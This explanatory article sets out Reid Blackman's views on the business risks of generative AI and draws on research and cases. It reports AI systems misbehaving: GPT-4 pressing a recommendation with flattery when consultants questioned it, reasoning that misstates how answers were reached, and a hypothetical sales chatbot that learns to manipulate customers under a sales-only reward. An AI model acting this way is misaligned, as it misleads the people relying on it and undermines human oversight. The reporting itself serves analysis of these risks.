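# Reid Blackman on the risks of generative AI and large language models for business

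## Why did Blackman think generative AI changed the risks for companies?

Reid Blackman is a former philosophy professor who advises large companies on the ethical, legal and reputational risks of artificial intelligence. In August 2023, within nine months of OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT, he published "Generative AI-nxiety" in Harvard Business Review. In it, he argued that generative AI, which produces new text, images, code or other content on request, exposed companies to risks that the usual approach to AI ethics did not cover. He made the same case that month to the Fortune writer Estrada (2023), in *Feeling anxious about A.I.?*, and at greater length in The Shifting Privacy Left Podcast's *"Building Ethical Machines" with Reid Blackman, PhD (Virtue Consultants)*.

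Blackman came to the subject from academic ethics. He taught philosophy for ten years, at Colgate University and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, and *Reid Blackman, PhD*, a profile from the company directors' association NACD, lists his research in journals such as the European Journal of Philosophy and Erkenntnis. While teaching, he ran a fireworks wholesaling business and mentored start-ups, which gave him the idea of an ethics consultancy. At first he saw no customers for one. When engineers began to raise alarms about AI's social effects, he saw "a potential market for it", as he put it in MOSTLY AI's *AI ethics is science, not just philosophy* (2022). He founded the consultancy, Virtue, and in 2022 published his first book, "Ethical Machines", mainly for senior executives at large corporations.

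Blackman's firm, Virtue, sells advice on the risks he describes. Its page for prospective clients, *Making AI ethics actionable & measurable*, offers training, assessments and complete AI ethical risk programs, which are the statements, policies, committees, procedures and measures a company uses to try to avoid ethical harm from AI. Gotham Artists' *Reid Blackman Speaker Profile* lists Amazon, Merck and US Bank among the firm's clients and gives his speaking fee as $20,000 to $30,000. His commercial interest is apparent in places. Virtue's page describes these programs as complex and says building them takes expertise, while Blackman told MOSTLY AI's podcast that the work is "not that hard", at least in principle, and that the only obstacle is corporate will. He has acknowledged this interest, however. In *Practical Ethics with Reid Blackman*, a 2023 interview on the Pondering AI podcast,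 he suggested that companies involve an ethicist and added that he hated saying so because it sounded self-serving.

### The risks companies already knew

Before ChatGPT, most of the AI that companies used was what Blackman calls narrow AI, machine learning built for one task. For example, a bank's data scientists train a model on records of past loans to find which features of an applicant were associated with repayment. The model then scores new applicants and does nothing else. The bank knows who built the model, what data they used and which decision it is for, so a committee can examine it before anyone relies on it.

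Developers train a large language model (LLM) on huge amounts of text to predict what text comes next, and usually train it further to follow instructions. The same model can then do many tasks, such as drafting a contract, summarising a medical file or answering a customer's complaint, and the user decides which.

Corporate programs for narrow AI centred on bias, privacy violations and models whose workings nobody can explain, the same three risks around which Blackman organised his advice in *Ethical Machines*. Bias arises because machine learning finds patterns in data, and where the data reflect past discrimination, the model is likely to learn it. In SAP's *Giving AI a moral compass*, an interview about the book, Blackman cited Optum, a health services company. Regulators investigated it in 2019 over an algorithm that allegedly led doctors and nurses to pay more attention to white patients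 than to sicker Black ones. Correcting bias can also create a legal risk. A bank that wants its mortgage model to treat groups more fairly may have to take race or gender into account, which, Blackman pointed out, anti-discrimination law forbids.

Blackman's favourite privacy example is a telephone company that knows from its cell towers where a customer goes. Even if holding that data violates nobody's privacy, an AI system can combine it with a public list of cancer treatment centres' addresses and infer that the customer visits one every Wednesday at 3:30 and probably has cancer. That inference violates the customer's privacy, and a team that checks only the data it collects will miss it.

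The last of the older risks is the "black box". A model may rely on a pattern too complex for a person to follow, and a bank that uses such a model to refuse a mortgage may be unable to tell the applicant why. Blackman said in 2022 that even the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, had not settled how much explanation companies owed.

### What ChatGPT changed

All three risks also apply to generative AI, but Blackman's argument in 2023 began with who had access to it. Some companies had worked with LLMs before November 2022, he told Estrada, but the people using them were data scientists. ChatGPT, followed by Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard, made the technology available to everyone in the organisation. He called this a "double-edged sword". Many more people would be trying the tools, so a company would discover many more ways to make or save money, but any one of those people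 could damage the brand if they worked without limits.

The deeper difficulty is that a company cannot predict every use of generative AI, because so many people can use it, in so many settings and for so many purposes. Blackman made this point most plainly three years later, in People Managing People's *Why Traditional AI Risk Frameworks Are Breaking Down* (2026). A company can stop a loan model before launch, but it has no similar chance to step in before an analyst pastes a client's file into a chatbot.

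Blackman told Estrada that executives feared missing out while competitors used the technology to innovate and cut costs, but also worried about how to use it safely. He thought this anxiety was justified only if a company lacked the systems and structure to deal with the risks. Large companies manage risks all the time, and he saw this as one more kind, though one they had not handled before. His position is calmer than the article's title suggests. It is also convenient for him as a consultant, because he sells help with managing those risks.

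The survey figures in Estrada's article support the first fear better than the second. PwC polled more than 600 senior executives. Of these, 59% intended to invest in new technologies within 12 to 18 months, and 52% of the finance chiefs planned to prioritize generative AI and advanced analytics. The obstacles Estrada reported were getting measurable value from the technology (88%), its cost (85%) and training people (84%), and did not include harm to customers or the brand. A later survey comes closer to the mixture Blackman described. Fortune (2025) reported that only 6% of companies fully trusted AI agents (language models that use digital tools and choose for themselves how to reach a goal) to run core business processes, yet 72% of respondents said the agents' benefits outweighed the risks.

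To the older risks Blackman added four which, in his view, belong to generative AI in particular and cut across industries:

- The hallucination problem: a model presents false or invented content as fact, and people tend to believe it.
- The deliberation problem: a model that gives reasons for its answer seems to have weighed them, when the explanation may have nothing to do with how it arrived at the answer.
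- The sleazy salesperson problem: a company can build a sales chatbot so good at manipulating customers that they stop trusting the company.
- The problem of shared responsibility: a handful of firms build the models and many others adapt them, so it is unclear who must answer for the harm when something goes wrong.

Some of these were less new than others. Companies had been buying narrow AI from outside vendors for years, often through their personnel or marketing departments, and this had already raised the question of who is responsible for a purchased system.

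Blackman left some broader concerns about AI off his list. He told The Shifting Privacy Left Podcast that misinformation was a legitimate concern and that it was too soon to tell about job losses. He was sympathetic to people who dismissed talk of AI as a threat to human existence. He thought most corporations neither needed to do anything about these issues nor could, and he did not think businesses had an obligation to keep staff whose work a machine could do more efficiently. In his view, a food company or a bank should focus on the harms its own use of AI might cause. This keeps the task manageable, but a company could follow all his advice without ever discussing how AI affects its own workforce.

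He did not expect companies to take up even this narrower task on their own. In the Pondering AI interview, he summarised his New York Times essay on the release of ChatGPT and its rivals. He said self-regulation would fail in many cases because each firm wants to announce its product first and so releases it before checking for ethical risks. He wanted governments to rule out the worst outcomes and leave companies free to disagree about the rest. He estimated that more than half of companies still had no AI ethical risk program because they did "not feel the pain yet", and he thought only strict, well-enforced regulation would change that. Such regulation would also bring Virtue more clients, though that is no reason to doubt his point about competition.

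### The program he recommended in 2023

Through Estrada, Blackman advised finance chiefs to build an AI ethical risk program that ran from high-level statements through governance, policies, procedures and workflows to measurable indicators. The podcasts describe these steps in more detail.

The company first writes down its standards. Blackman considered most corporate ethics statements useless because they are so general that nobody could object to them. Even the Ku Klux Klan, he said, would sign a paper in favour of fairness. He suggested giving each value guardrails, or things the company will always or never do, with roughly three to seven for each value. A promise never to sell customer data to third parties, for example, tells employees what "We value your privacy" means and gives them something to check.

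The company then compares those standards with its existing policies, risk committees, staff and division of responsibilities. Blackman says most organisations skip this step and run into trouble later. The data science team starts an ethics program, the risk department hears about it late and objects that it does not match how the company handles other risks, and the work stops. A start-up of 50 people can skip the comparison because it has few structures to compare.

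The company writes its framework and a plan for putting it into practice only after that. Blackman wanted the chief data officer or chief analytics officer to own the program, and the chief executive and the board to advocate for it. Staff would learn to spot ethically doubtful cases and pass them to a committee drawn from several departments, ideally including an ethicist. He proposed phasing this in, beginning with the outcomes a company would find most disastrous. He was already calling these "ethical nightmares", and in 2026 he built a new method, the Ethical Nightmare Challenge, around the phrase.

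The program also needs numbers, so that executives can tell whether it works. Blackman gave Estrada three examples of indicators:

- how many AI models deployed in, say, the past quarter led to discriminatory outcomes
- how many models caused concerns about insider trading
- how many deployed models brought a short-term financial gain but long-term damage to the company's reputation or stakeholders.

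These are odd choices for the problem he had just described. Each counts problems after they have arisen, so a company that never looks for discrimination will report none. They also count models, which suits a bank with a dozen scoring systems. But an employee who passes on bad advice from ChatGPT to a client has deployed no model, and so would probably not show up in any of the three. Blackman did say that a program should measure its rollout and employees' compliance as well as its impact, and a company could track how many of its staff have had training. But his examples come from narrow AI, where the approach was developed.

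### Why not simply ban the tools?

Blackman advised companies against banning chatbots out of worry about what employees might do with them. He argued that a ban would give up real opportunities to innovate and would work only if employees obeyed it. He told Estrada that "they will" use the tools regardless, so it is better to train them to do so safely. He offered no figures for this prediction, but he said on Pondering AI's podcast that when he asked companies whether anyone on their staff was using ChatGPT, they did not know. A company that does not know this would have trouble enforcing a ban. Blackman's view had barely changed by 2026, when he called restricting access "a stopgap measure at best".

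Blackman objected to blanket bans but not to rules in general. On The Shifting Privacy Left Podcast, he advised engineers to work out how to keep personal information and sensitive corporate data out of prompts. He also suggested they consider whether to run a model on the company's own servers, so that nothing employees type goes to another firm.

All of this takes money and time, and somebody has to persuade the executives who control both. Blackman advised talking to them about avoiding distrust instead of building trust. More trust is "nice to have", he said, and an executive with targets to meet will agree politely and move on. But when a company loses trust, customers leave, complain on social media and perhaps attract a regulator. So the company should start by defining a floor below which it will not go. He also had a moral reason for this order, since he holds that the duty to do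 no harm comes before any duty to do good. Finally, he argued that once "AI for good" becomes the aim, companies treat it as corporate social responsibility, and it never reaches the people who design and release products.

The same thinking explains why he speaks of "ethical risk" more often than "ethics". Many executives hear "ethics" as subjective or as a call to be do-gooders, whereas every large company already has risk officers and a budget for them. He was wary of the popular alternative, "responsible AI", because companies include cybersecurity and engineering quality in it, do well on those, and neglect the ethical questions they find uncomfortable.

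The podcast's host, the privacy specialist Debra Farber, liked the emphasis on distrust but had doubts about threats in general. In her experience, warnings about fines and enforcement had not moved executives, because few companies face a large fine. Talk of losing sales or being refused insurance had worked better. Blackman did not dispute this. He said that only some people respond to negative language, and that whoever is making the case has to find out whether their audience does.

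## Why does he warn against trusting a language model's answers and explanations?

Blackman expected employees to use chatbots whatever the rules say, so employees need to know when not to believe what chatbots tell them. Two of his four risks concern this. Hallucination affects the chatbot's answer, and the deliberation problem affects the explanation it gives when a user asks why. Blackman considers the deliberation problem harder to see, and it can mislead people who are already wary of hallucination.

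### Why models produce false statements

A language model writes its reply piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. It learns what is likely from patterns in its training data, many of which are about how text is structured. A legal citation, for example, has two parties, a court and a year, so a model can produce a convincing one whether or not the case exists. Nothing in this process compares the output with the facts unless the developer connects the model to a search engine or a database.

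In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation starts with facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from regularities in text, but no regularity connects a name to a birthday. They compare writing true statements with the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones, when half are of each kind. They prove that a model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in sorting, provided that wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated, as they usually are after the first stage of training. A person's birthday has 364 wrong dates and one right one. A model that has never seen the date can only sort by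 chance and gets about half the cases wrong, so nearly every such birthday it states will be false.

In the same analysis, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data gives a rough estimate of how many are missing from it. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model that has been through only this first stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence in its training data is true.

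Developers then train the model further, and could reward it for admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the industry's own tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only raise the score. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined use this right-or-wrong grading. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the test instructions. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, whose models compete on these tests, so they had some reason to blame the tests, but the arithmetic is sound regardless.

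They also reject the common view that hallucination is inevitable, because a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, and otherwise replies "I don't know", would never hallucinate. But such a system would be of little use for the open-ended work companies buy language models to do, such as drafting a contract.

### How often it happens

Hallucination rates depend on the questions in a test and how errors are counted. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured one narrow kind of hallucination, invented software packages. Packages are ready-made components that programmers download by name, and an attacker who registers an invented name can deliver malicious code to anyone who trusts the model's suggestion. In almost 40,000 responses from each of five models, the share of mentioned packages that did not exist ranged from 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini).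 The lowest rate was about the same as GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% in a similar test in 2024.

GPT-5.4-mini went from worst to best when the researchers counted responses instead of package mentions, mainly because it refused 31.51% of the prompts. An invented package appeared in 2.15% of its responses. A company choosing between models therefore has to decide how many refusals it will accept in exchange for fewer invented packages.

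None of those five is among the strongest models now on sale. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall and hallucination in commercially relevant subjects, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, answering 68% of questions correctly and getting the rest wrong or declining to answer. But it comes third on the overall score, which also takes hallucination into account and is closer to the grading that Kalai and colleagues wanted. Gemini 4 Carbon comes first, which shows that the model with the most right answers need not be the most reliable.

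Even a low error rate can be expensive when a firm sells its accuracy. In 2025 Deloitte refunded part of its fee for a report to the Australian government. The report cited academic research that did not exist and included a made-up court quotation, according to the software vendor Capacity. Deloitte has plenty of staff who can check references, so the case raises the question of why nobody caught the errors before the client received the report.

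### Why people believe the answers

Blackman's reason is automation bias, the human tendency to trust a computer's output too readily. On Shifting Privacy Left, he said the trouble with hallucination was "not merely" that models produce false information, but also that people believe it. People are lazy, want a quick answer, and assume that machines are reliable because they are "mathy". He thinks a warning does not help much because users easily make exceptions. They accept that the chatbot sometimes invents things, but when an answer makes sense to them, they decide that this is not one of those times.

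Experiments have found that people tend to follow an AI's suggestions even when they are wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, a smaller but still large drop.

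However, the radiologists saw a suggested category rather than a paragraph of confident prose. The review calls it plausible that fluent language makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly. Blackman's account of hallucination depends only on ordinary automation bias, which is well supported. The effect of fluent, confident language matters more for the deliberation problem.

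### What the deliberation problem claims

Blackman uses the example of a financial services firm whose chatbot gives investment advice. A customer asks for the reasons behind a recommendation. "LLMs don't deliberate. They don't weigh pros and cons," he said on the podcast. He says the model predicts words that fit the conversation so far, and does the same when asked to explain itself. The result is "more like a post facto explanation". It reads well, but the customer still doesn't know why the model gave that advice.

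Blackman's warning contains two claims, that a language model does not weigh reasons in reaching an answer and that its later explanation does not describe what produced the answer. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a model might weigh reasons and then misreport them.

Suppose a bank's chatbot advises a 60-year-old customer to move her savings from shares into the bank's own bond fund. When she asks why, it replies that she will retire soon, that bonds fluctuate less than shares and that the fund's fees are low. These may be good reasons, and a human adviser might give the same ones. But the bank may have trained the model on old conversations in which its staff nearly always recommended that fund. The chatbot might then have recommended it to a 30-year-old too, with other sensible reasons. The customer cannot tell, because she sees only her own conversation and went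 to the chatbot because she is not an expert. She was right to question the first answer, but doing so has made her more confident in it.

### Do models weigh reasons?

The first claim holds up less well now, because developers have since trained reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Kalai and colleagues compare how two DeepSeek models count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3, which answered without such steps, gave two or three. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spells the word out, checks each letter and reliably arrives at one. Language models receive text in chunks, here "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", so spelling out the word gives R1 separate letters to count, which V3 did not have. In this case, the written steps seem to contribute to the answer.

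Predicting the next word also doesn't imply that a model cannot weigh anything, because how a system produces its output is little evidence of what happens before each word. Kalai and colleagues remark that, from a purely statistical view, next-word prediction is no more significant than the fact that people speak one word at a time.

A philosopher could still hold that deliberation requires more than useful intermediate steps, such as understanding the reasons or caring about the outcome. A bank can leave that question open, but it needs to know whether the customer's age and income affect the advice as they should, and a reasoning model may well take both into account. The claim that "they don't weigh pros and cons" is too sweeping for such models.

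### Do the explanations report the real reasons?

The second claim has held up better. Researchers call a model's written reasoning "faithful" if the steps correspond to the process that produced the answer. They cannot easily read that process, so they look for inconsistencies in behaviour. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for these using ordinary test questions, without planting hints or altering the model's reasoning. For example, a model asked whether A is larger than B, and separately whether B is larger than A, might answer yes both times and argue plausibly for each. This is a sign of unfaithfulness, because the two arguments cannot both reflect a consistent judgement about size. Reasoning models did better than others in this study, but were still not entirely faithful.

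Other researchers have altered models' written reasoning to test whether their answers depend on it. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews several such experiments. In one, on Anthropic's Claude models, the researchers cut the written steps short, inserted mistakes or reworded them. If corrupting the steps doesn't change the answer, the model was probably not relying on them. The results varied by model and task, so a company cannot assume that a model that relies on its written steps for arithmetic will also do so for questions about pensions.

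A further experiment in the review, which used hints about which answer the user favoured, found three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts. But it tested only this type of hint, on one set of exam questions. Another study found that a model's reasoning can look faithful and still leave out a factor that mattered. In the bank's case, every sentence about retirement and fees could be accurate, yet the explanation could leave out the old sales conversations.

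These experiments mostly concern steps that a model writes before it answers. Blackman was talking about an explanation written afterwards, which cannot have helped to produce the answer. It may still be accurate, but the customer has even less reason to assume so. Work reviewed in *Lie to Me* also suggests that a model's internal reasoning may be more faithful than the text it shows to users, which is normally all that a bank's customer would see.

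Unfaithful explanations do more harm because people seem to take them into account. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained significant errors. It also cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect. Companies often ask for explanations as a safeguard, but these results suggest that an explanation can also make a bad recommendation harder to reject.

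### Can a human check catch the errors?

Estrada reported that Blackman recommended due diligence, monitoring and human intervention for both problems. Human intervention usually means a human in the loop, a person who checks the output before it takes effect. Blackman's example was a judge who considers an AI system's risk score along with other factors before sentencing a defendant.

He did not think human review was always wise. On Shifting Privacy Left, he said that in war, a person who must approve each response may be too slow against an enemy whose systems act immediately. A human expert may also overrule a system that is right, for instance by dismissing a cancer it has correctly detected. Where to put the person, and what they should do with the output, depended on the case.

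A study of staff at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) found that GPT-4 kept defending its recommendation when they questioned it. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes how 72 consultants used the model to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Researchers from MIT, Harvard and Warwick logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the model's replies when consultants questioned its suggestions. At first the replies added statistics and other material supporting the original recommendation. If the consultant persisted, they included apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the recommendation stayed the same. Further questions brought a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244. Walsh's 72 are those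 who tried to validate the output, which may explain the difference.

The finding complicates the common advice, which BCG itself has given, that users can often detect hallucinations "by simply asking if the LLM has erred". That may work for a simple factual error. But when a consultant questions a recommendation in the same chat, the reply comes from the same model and is also subject to the deliberation problem.

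The education researcher Downes (2026) objected that the study used OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023 and that the business case might have no correct answer. He added that a student might properly defend an analysis against a professor. Both objections have force, because newer models may respond differently to a challenge, and persisting with a recommendation is a fault only if the recommendation was wrong. Walsh gives no figure for how many consultants changed their minds. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, concluded that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised", but a study of one task and one old model cannot establish that.

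A newer experiment did measure whether people gave in. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The physicians recorded their own answers, then saw an LLM-based assistant's answer and its cited sources. After judging whether the sources supported that answer, they could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

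Blackman's warning bears on the correct answers that physicians abandoned. In 48 cases, the physician had been right and the assistant was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no citation seemed to support the assistant, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. The numbers are small, and physicians who already found the assistant's answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. They also had some reason to trust the citations, since the assistant was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question saw support for its answer, compared with 65.8% otherwise. But these were specialists who had committed to an answer and examined the evidence, and most companies ask less of a reviewer.

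People may check a model's output less carefully as models improve. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who also worked on the consultant study, ran a field experiment with recruiters on what happens as the quality of AI assistance rises. According to a summary by the HBS AI Institute at Harvard Business School, he warns that people who think an AI is very good risk "falling asleep at the wheel" and following it without thinking. A reviewer who finds an error in every thirtieth document may read less closely than one who finds an error in every third.

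A person working with the AI does not necessarily improve on its performance either. *AI Consilium* reviews three randomised trials of AI help for doctors, and doctors with the AI did not automatically do better than the AI alone in any of them. In one trial, doctors who used GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks than doctors without it, but took longer. A company that adopts chatbots to save time may be reluctant to spend time checking their answers.

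The consultant study suggests that employees verify facts outside the chat, where the model's replies cannot influence them. It also recommends "judge agents", separate AI systems that criticise the first one's output. These would not get tired, but they can also make mistakes. Kalai and colleagues note that language models grading test answers sometimes mark a confident wrong answer as correct.

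Blackman's other two remedies, due diligence and monitoring, rely less on one person noticing an error during a conversation. Before launch, the bank could test its investment chatbot with questions its own advisers can already answer. It could also submit the same customer's details several times, changing only the age. If the chatbot recommends the bond fund to everyone from 30 to 80, age is not the reason, whatever explanation the customer receives. After launch, staff who took no part in the conversations could repeat the test and compare a sample of real replies with the fund's documents.

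## How could these systems harm customers and staff, and who is responsible?

A bank's chatbot can mislead customers without anyone at the bank intending it. A company can also harm customers with a chatbot that does what the company trained it to do. Blackman calls this the sleazy salesperson problem.

### A chatbot trained only to sell

On The Shifting Privacy Left Podcast, Blackman imagined a company telling its model to read a book on negotiation, or on how to "press people's emotional buttons", and then use what it teaches on customers. He thought this could easily happen and that the company would lose customers' trust.

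A company could get the same result without choosing such a book. Suppose a mattress retailer trains its chatbot by rewarding it for every conversation that ends in a purchase. The chatbot tries different replies, and training makes the ones that lead to sales more likely. When it compares mattresses honestly, 50 of every 1,000 visitors buy one. When it tells hesitant visitors that the price goes up at midnight, and asks those with back pain how many more nights they can bear, 65 buy. Training will favour the second approach, though nobody at the retailer told the chatbot to frighten people. If 25 of those 65 buyers return their mattresses, compared with 5 of the 50, the retailer ends up with 40 lasting sales instead of 45. Training can't correct for this because the reward doesn't count returns.

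Online shops used pressure and obstruction long before chatbots, for example by letting customers delete an account only from a desktop computer. But a web page cannot respond to what a customer has just said, such as a remark about her back. Lachman (2026), in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, points out that a used car salesman's profit motive is obvious and the customer can walk away. A chatbot can make a pitch that exploits one person's fears while sounding like a trusted friend.

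Blackman did not say on the podcast where persuasion turns into manipulation. He discussed what manipulation is, and whether it is always bad, with the philosopher Michael Klenk on his own podcast, Ethical Machines, but his summary of the episode doesn't answer either question. El-Sayed and Brown (2024) distinguish rational persuasion, in which generative AI relies on relevant facts, sound reasoning or other trustworthy evidence, from manipulation, in which it exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information.

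By that definition, the midnight deadline is manipulative if the retailer made it up. If the price really goes up at midnight, the customer would want to know, so mentioning it may help her. The question about her back is harder to classify, because her pain is a good reason to buy a better mattress and also makes her easier to rush. A retailer would have to settle cases like this before it could train a chatbot to avoid manipulation or test whether it does.

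Blackman's argument about trust applies only when customers notice the manipulation and stop trusting the company. A skilful chatbot may manipulate them without their noticing, and the retailer would then have wronged its customers without damaging its reputation. Blackman thinks that would still be wrong, since he holds that companies have a duty to do no harm, but an executive who accepted only his business argument would have no reason to stop it.

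### How persuasive are language models?

Two large experiments published in 2025 tested whether language models can change people's opinions. In one, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people in the United States debate social and political questions online against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, gender and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that a participant would move towards its side were 81.2% higher than with a human opponent who had none. If the two opponents would otherwise have been equally persuasive, this means GPT-4 came out ahead about 64% of the time, not that it persuaded 81% more people. Without the facts, GPT-4 had no clear advantage over people.

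Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with 76,977 participants in the United Kingdom, 19 models and 707 political issues. They found that personal information added little to the models' persuasiveness. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it in how to persuade added up to 27%. The models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

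The second study is more relevant to the mattress retailer because its researchers also rewarded models for changing minds, and the models made more false statements as a result. A company that trains a chatbot only for conversions could therefore make its hallucination problem worse. This also makes manipulation harder to spot, because a chatbot that gives customers plenty of factual claims looks like El-Sayed and Brown's rational persuader until somebody checks them.

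Neither experiment involved selling. Participants rated their opinions on a scale, whereas customers have to spend money and can compare prices or ask a friend first. Customers also know that a shop wants to sell them something, which may make them wary. On the other hand, a retailer can learn from thousands of real purchases and may know a customer's order history, which is more useful for selling than her age. The studies show that a short conversation can change opinions and that training can increase the effect, but they didn't measure sales.

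They also measured persuasion in general, which includes honest argument. *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, doubts that a malicious AI or a malicious user of one could reliably manipulate people. It calls for more research on long-term influence, which matters to banks and insurers because their customers may talk to the same chatbot for years.

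### What happens to employees' skills?

Staff face a slower harm called deskilling, in which they lose a skill, or never acquire it, because a machine does the work. It was not among Blackman's four risks in 2023, and on his podcast it has come up mainly through his guests. In June 2026 the philosopher Emily Sullivan discussed scientific deskilling with him and argued that AI could increase scientific output while weakening inquiry. Blackman said he was "sympathetic to the promise of AI in science". In March 2026 Sven Nyholm, a professor of AI ethics, argued that AI may take away the meaning people find in working through a problem, and Blackman questioned how real or imminent that threat was.

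However, his own advice depends on skilled employees. He told People Managing People that he can use AI for all sorts of things because he knows when to check or reject its output. He wants companies to teach their staff the same professional judgement. A trainee who has only ever approved a chatbot's drafts may lack the judgement of an accountant who has prepared hundreds of tax returns.

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who use generative AI in office and professional work. The participants described 936 tasks and said whether they had thought critically during each one and how much effort it took. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more. Participants also said their work had shifted from producing material to checking the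 AI's output and adapting it to their needs.

The survey relies on people's accounts of their own thinking and did not test their skills before and after they started using AI, so it cannot show that anyone lost an ability. People may also sensibly think less about easy tasks that they trust an AI to do. But Lee and colleagues cite an older argument by Bainbridge, about automation in general, that explains how people could lose skills. When a machine takes over the routine cases and leaves people the exceptions, they no longer get the practice that routine cases gave them, so they are least prepared when a difficult case arrives.

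Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* reports more direct evidence from a 2025 study of endoscopists who routinely used AI during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, their detection rate for precancerous lesions was 22.4%, down from 28.4% before the AI was introduced. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use the AI, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. The AI also marked suspicious areas on a video image and generated no text. The study suggests that experienced professionals may get worse at a task when they have help with it, but we can't tell from it how quickly a lawyer who drafts with a chatbot would.

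Junior staff may have more to lose than experienced ones. Matt Beane, who studies technology and work at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Communications of the ACM that AI often makes senior engineers faster and better, but can hold back younger workers, who learn by working with experts. A law firm that gives its trainees' research to a chatbot saves money this year, but in ten years it may have too few partners who can tell when the chatbot is wrong.

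Some skills may be worth giving up. The philosopher Luciano Floridi argued on Blackman's podcast that writing might be like playing the violin, which not everyone has to learn. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks society should treat writing clearly, verifying calculations and analysing information as "non-negotiable" skills. A company can decide which skills to preserve in each job by asking which ones staff would need if the AI failed or gave a wrong answer. It could then have them do some of that work without AI. It could also make them wait before they see the AI's answer. In research cited by Lee and colleagues, this reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did.

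### Why responsibility is hard to divide

Harm to customers or staff raises the last of Blackman's four risks, shared responsibility. A bank or hospital buys access to a model from a developer such as OpenAI or Google, often trains it further on its own material (fine-tuning), and connects it to its own website. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, the fault may lie in the original training, the fine-tuning, the website or some combination. The bank or hospital can examine its own work, but it sees only the data and tests that the developer chooses to share.

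Blackman asks whether the developer gave the company enough information to check that the system was safe enough to deploy, which depends on how the system will be used. In his example, a company asks what data a model learned from, and the developer refuses to say because the data is its intellectual property. If the company goes ahead anyway, he says, it "certainly bears a lot of the responsibility", because it knew it didn't have enough information.

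Estrada reports that Blackman recommends a feasibility analysis when a company buys and fine-tunes a model. As part of the analysis, the company decides what counts as "sufficiently safe for deployment". Estrada gives no example of such a benchmark. For an airline's chatbot, it might be no more than one wrong answer in 1,000 test questions about refunds, and no answer that promises money the airline will not pay. The airline should set the benchmark before testing, because a team that has spent a year on a chatbot will be tempted to accept whatever score it gets. If the airline cannot test something important without information that the supplier withholds, the analysis should conclude that the project is not feasible.

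This is a heavy burden, and Blackman did not think buyers could carry it alone. He argued that if governments let developers sell on a "buyer beware" basis, careful companies will stay away and those most willing to take risks will buy. The public will then suffer the privacy violations and discrimination that the careful companies would have tried to prevent. He was therefore inclined to favour a law requiring developers to disclose enough for buyers to do their checks. Under such a law, a developer that refused one company the information could not simply sell to another without it.

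The argument is good, but disclosure would solve only part of the problem. An airline cannot tell from a list of training sources how a model will answer a grieving customer's question about refunds. For that, it needs the developer's test results and tests of its own. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Safeguarding AI* (2024) calls on developers to disclose not only their data sources but also the specific steps they take to reduce bias and privacy violations, and the tests they run to minimise hallucinations and harmful content.

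### The Air Canada case

A Canadian tribunal dealt with part of this question in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, flew and applied. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow refunds after travel. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page that stated the policy correctly.

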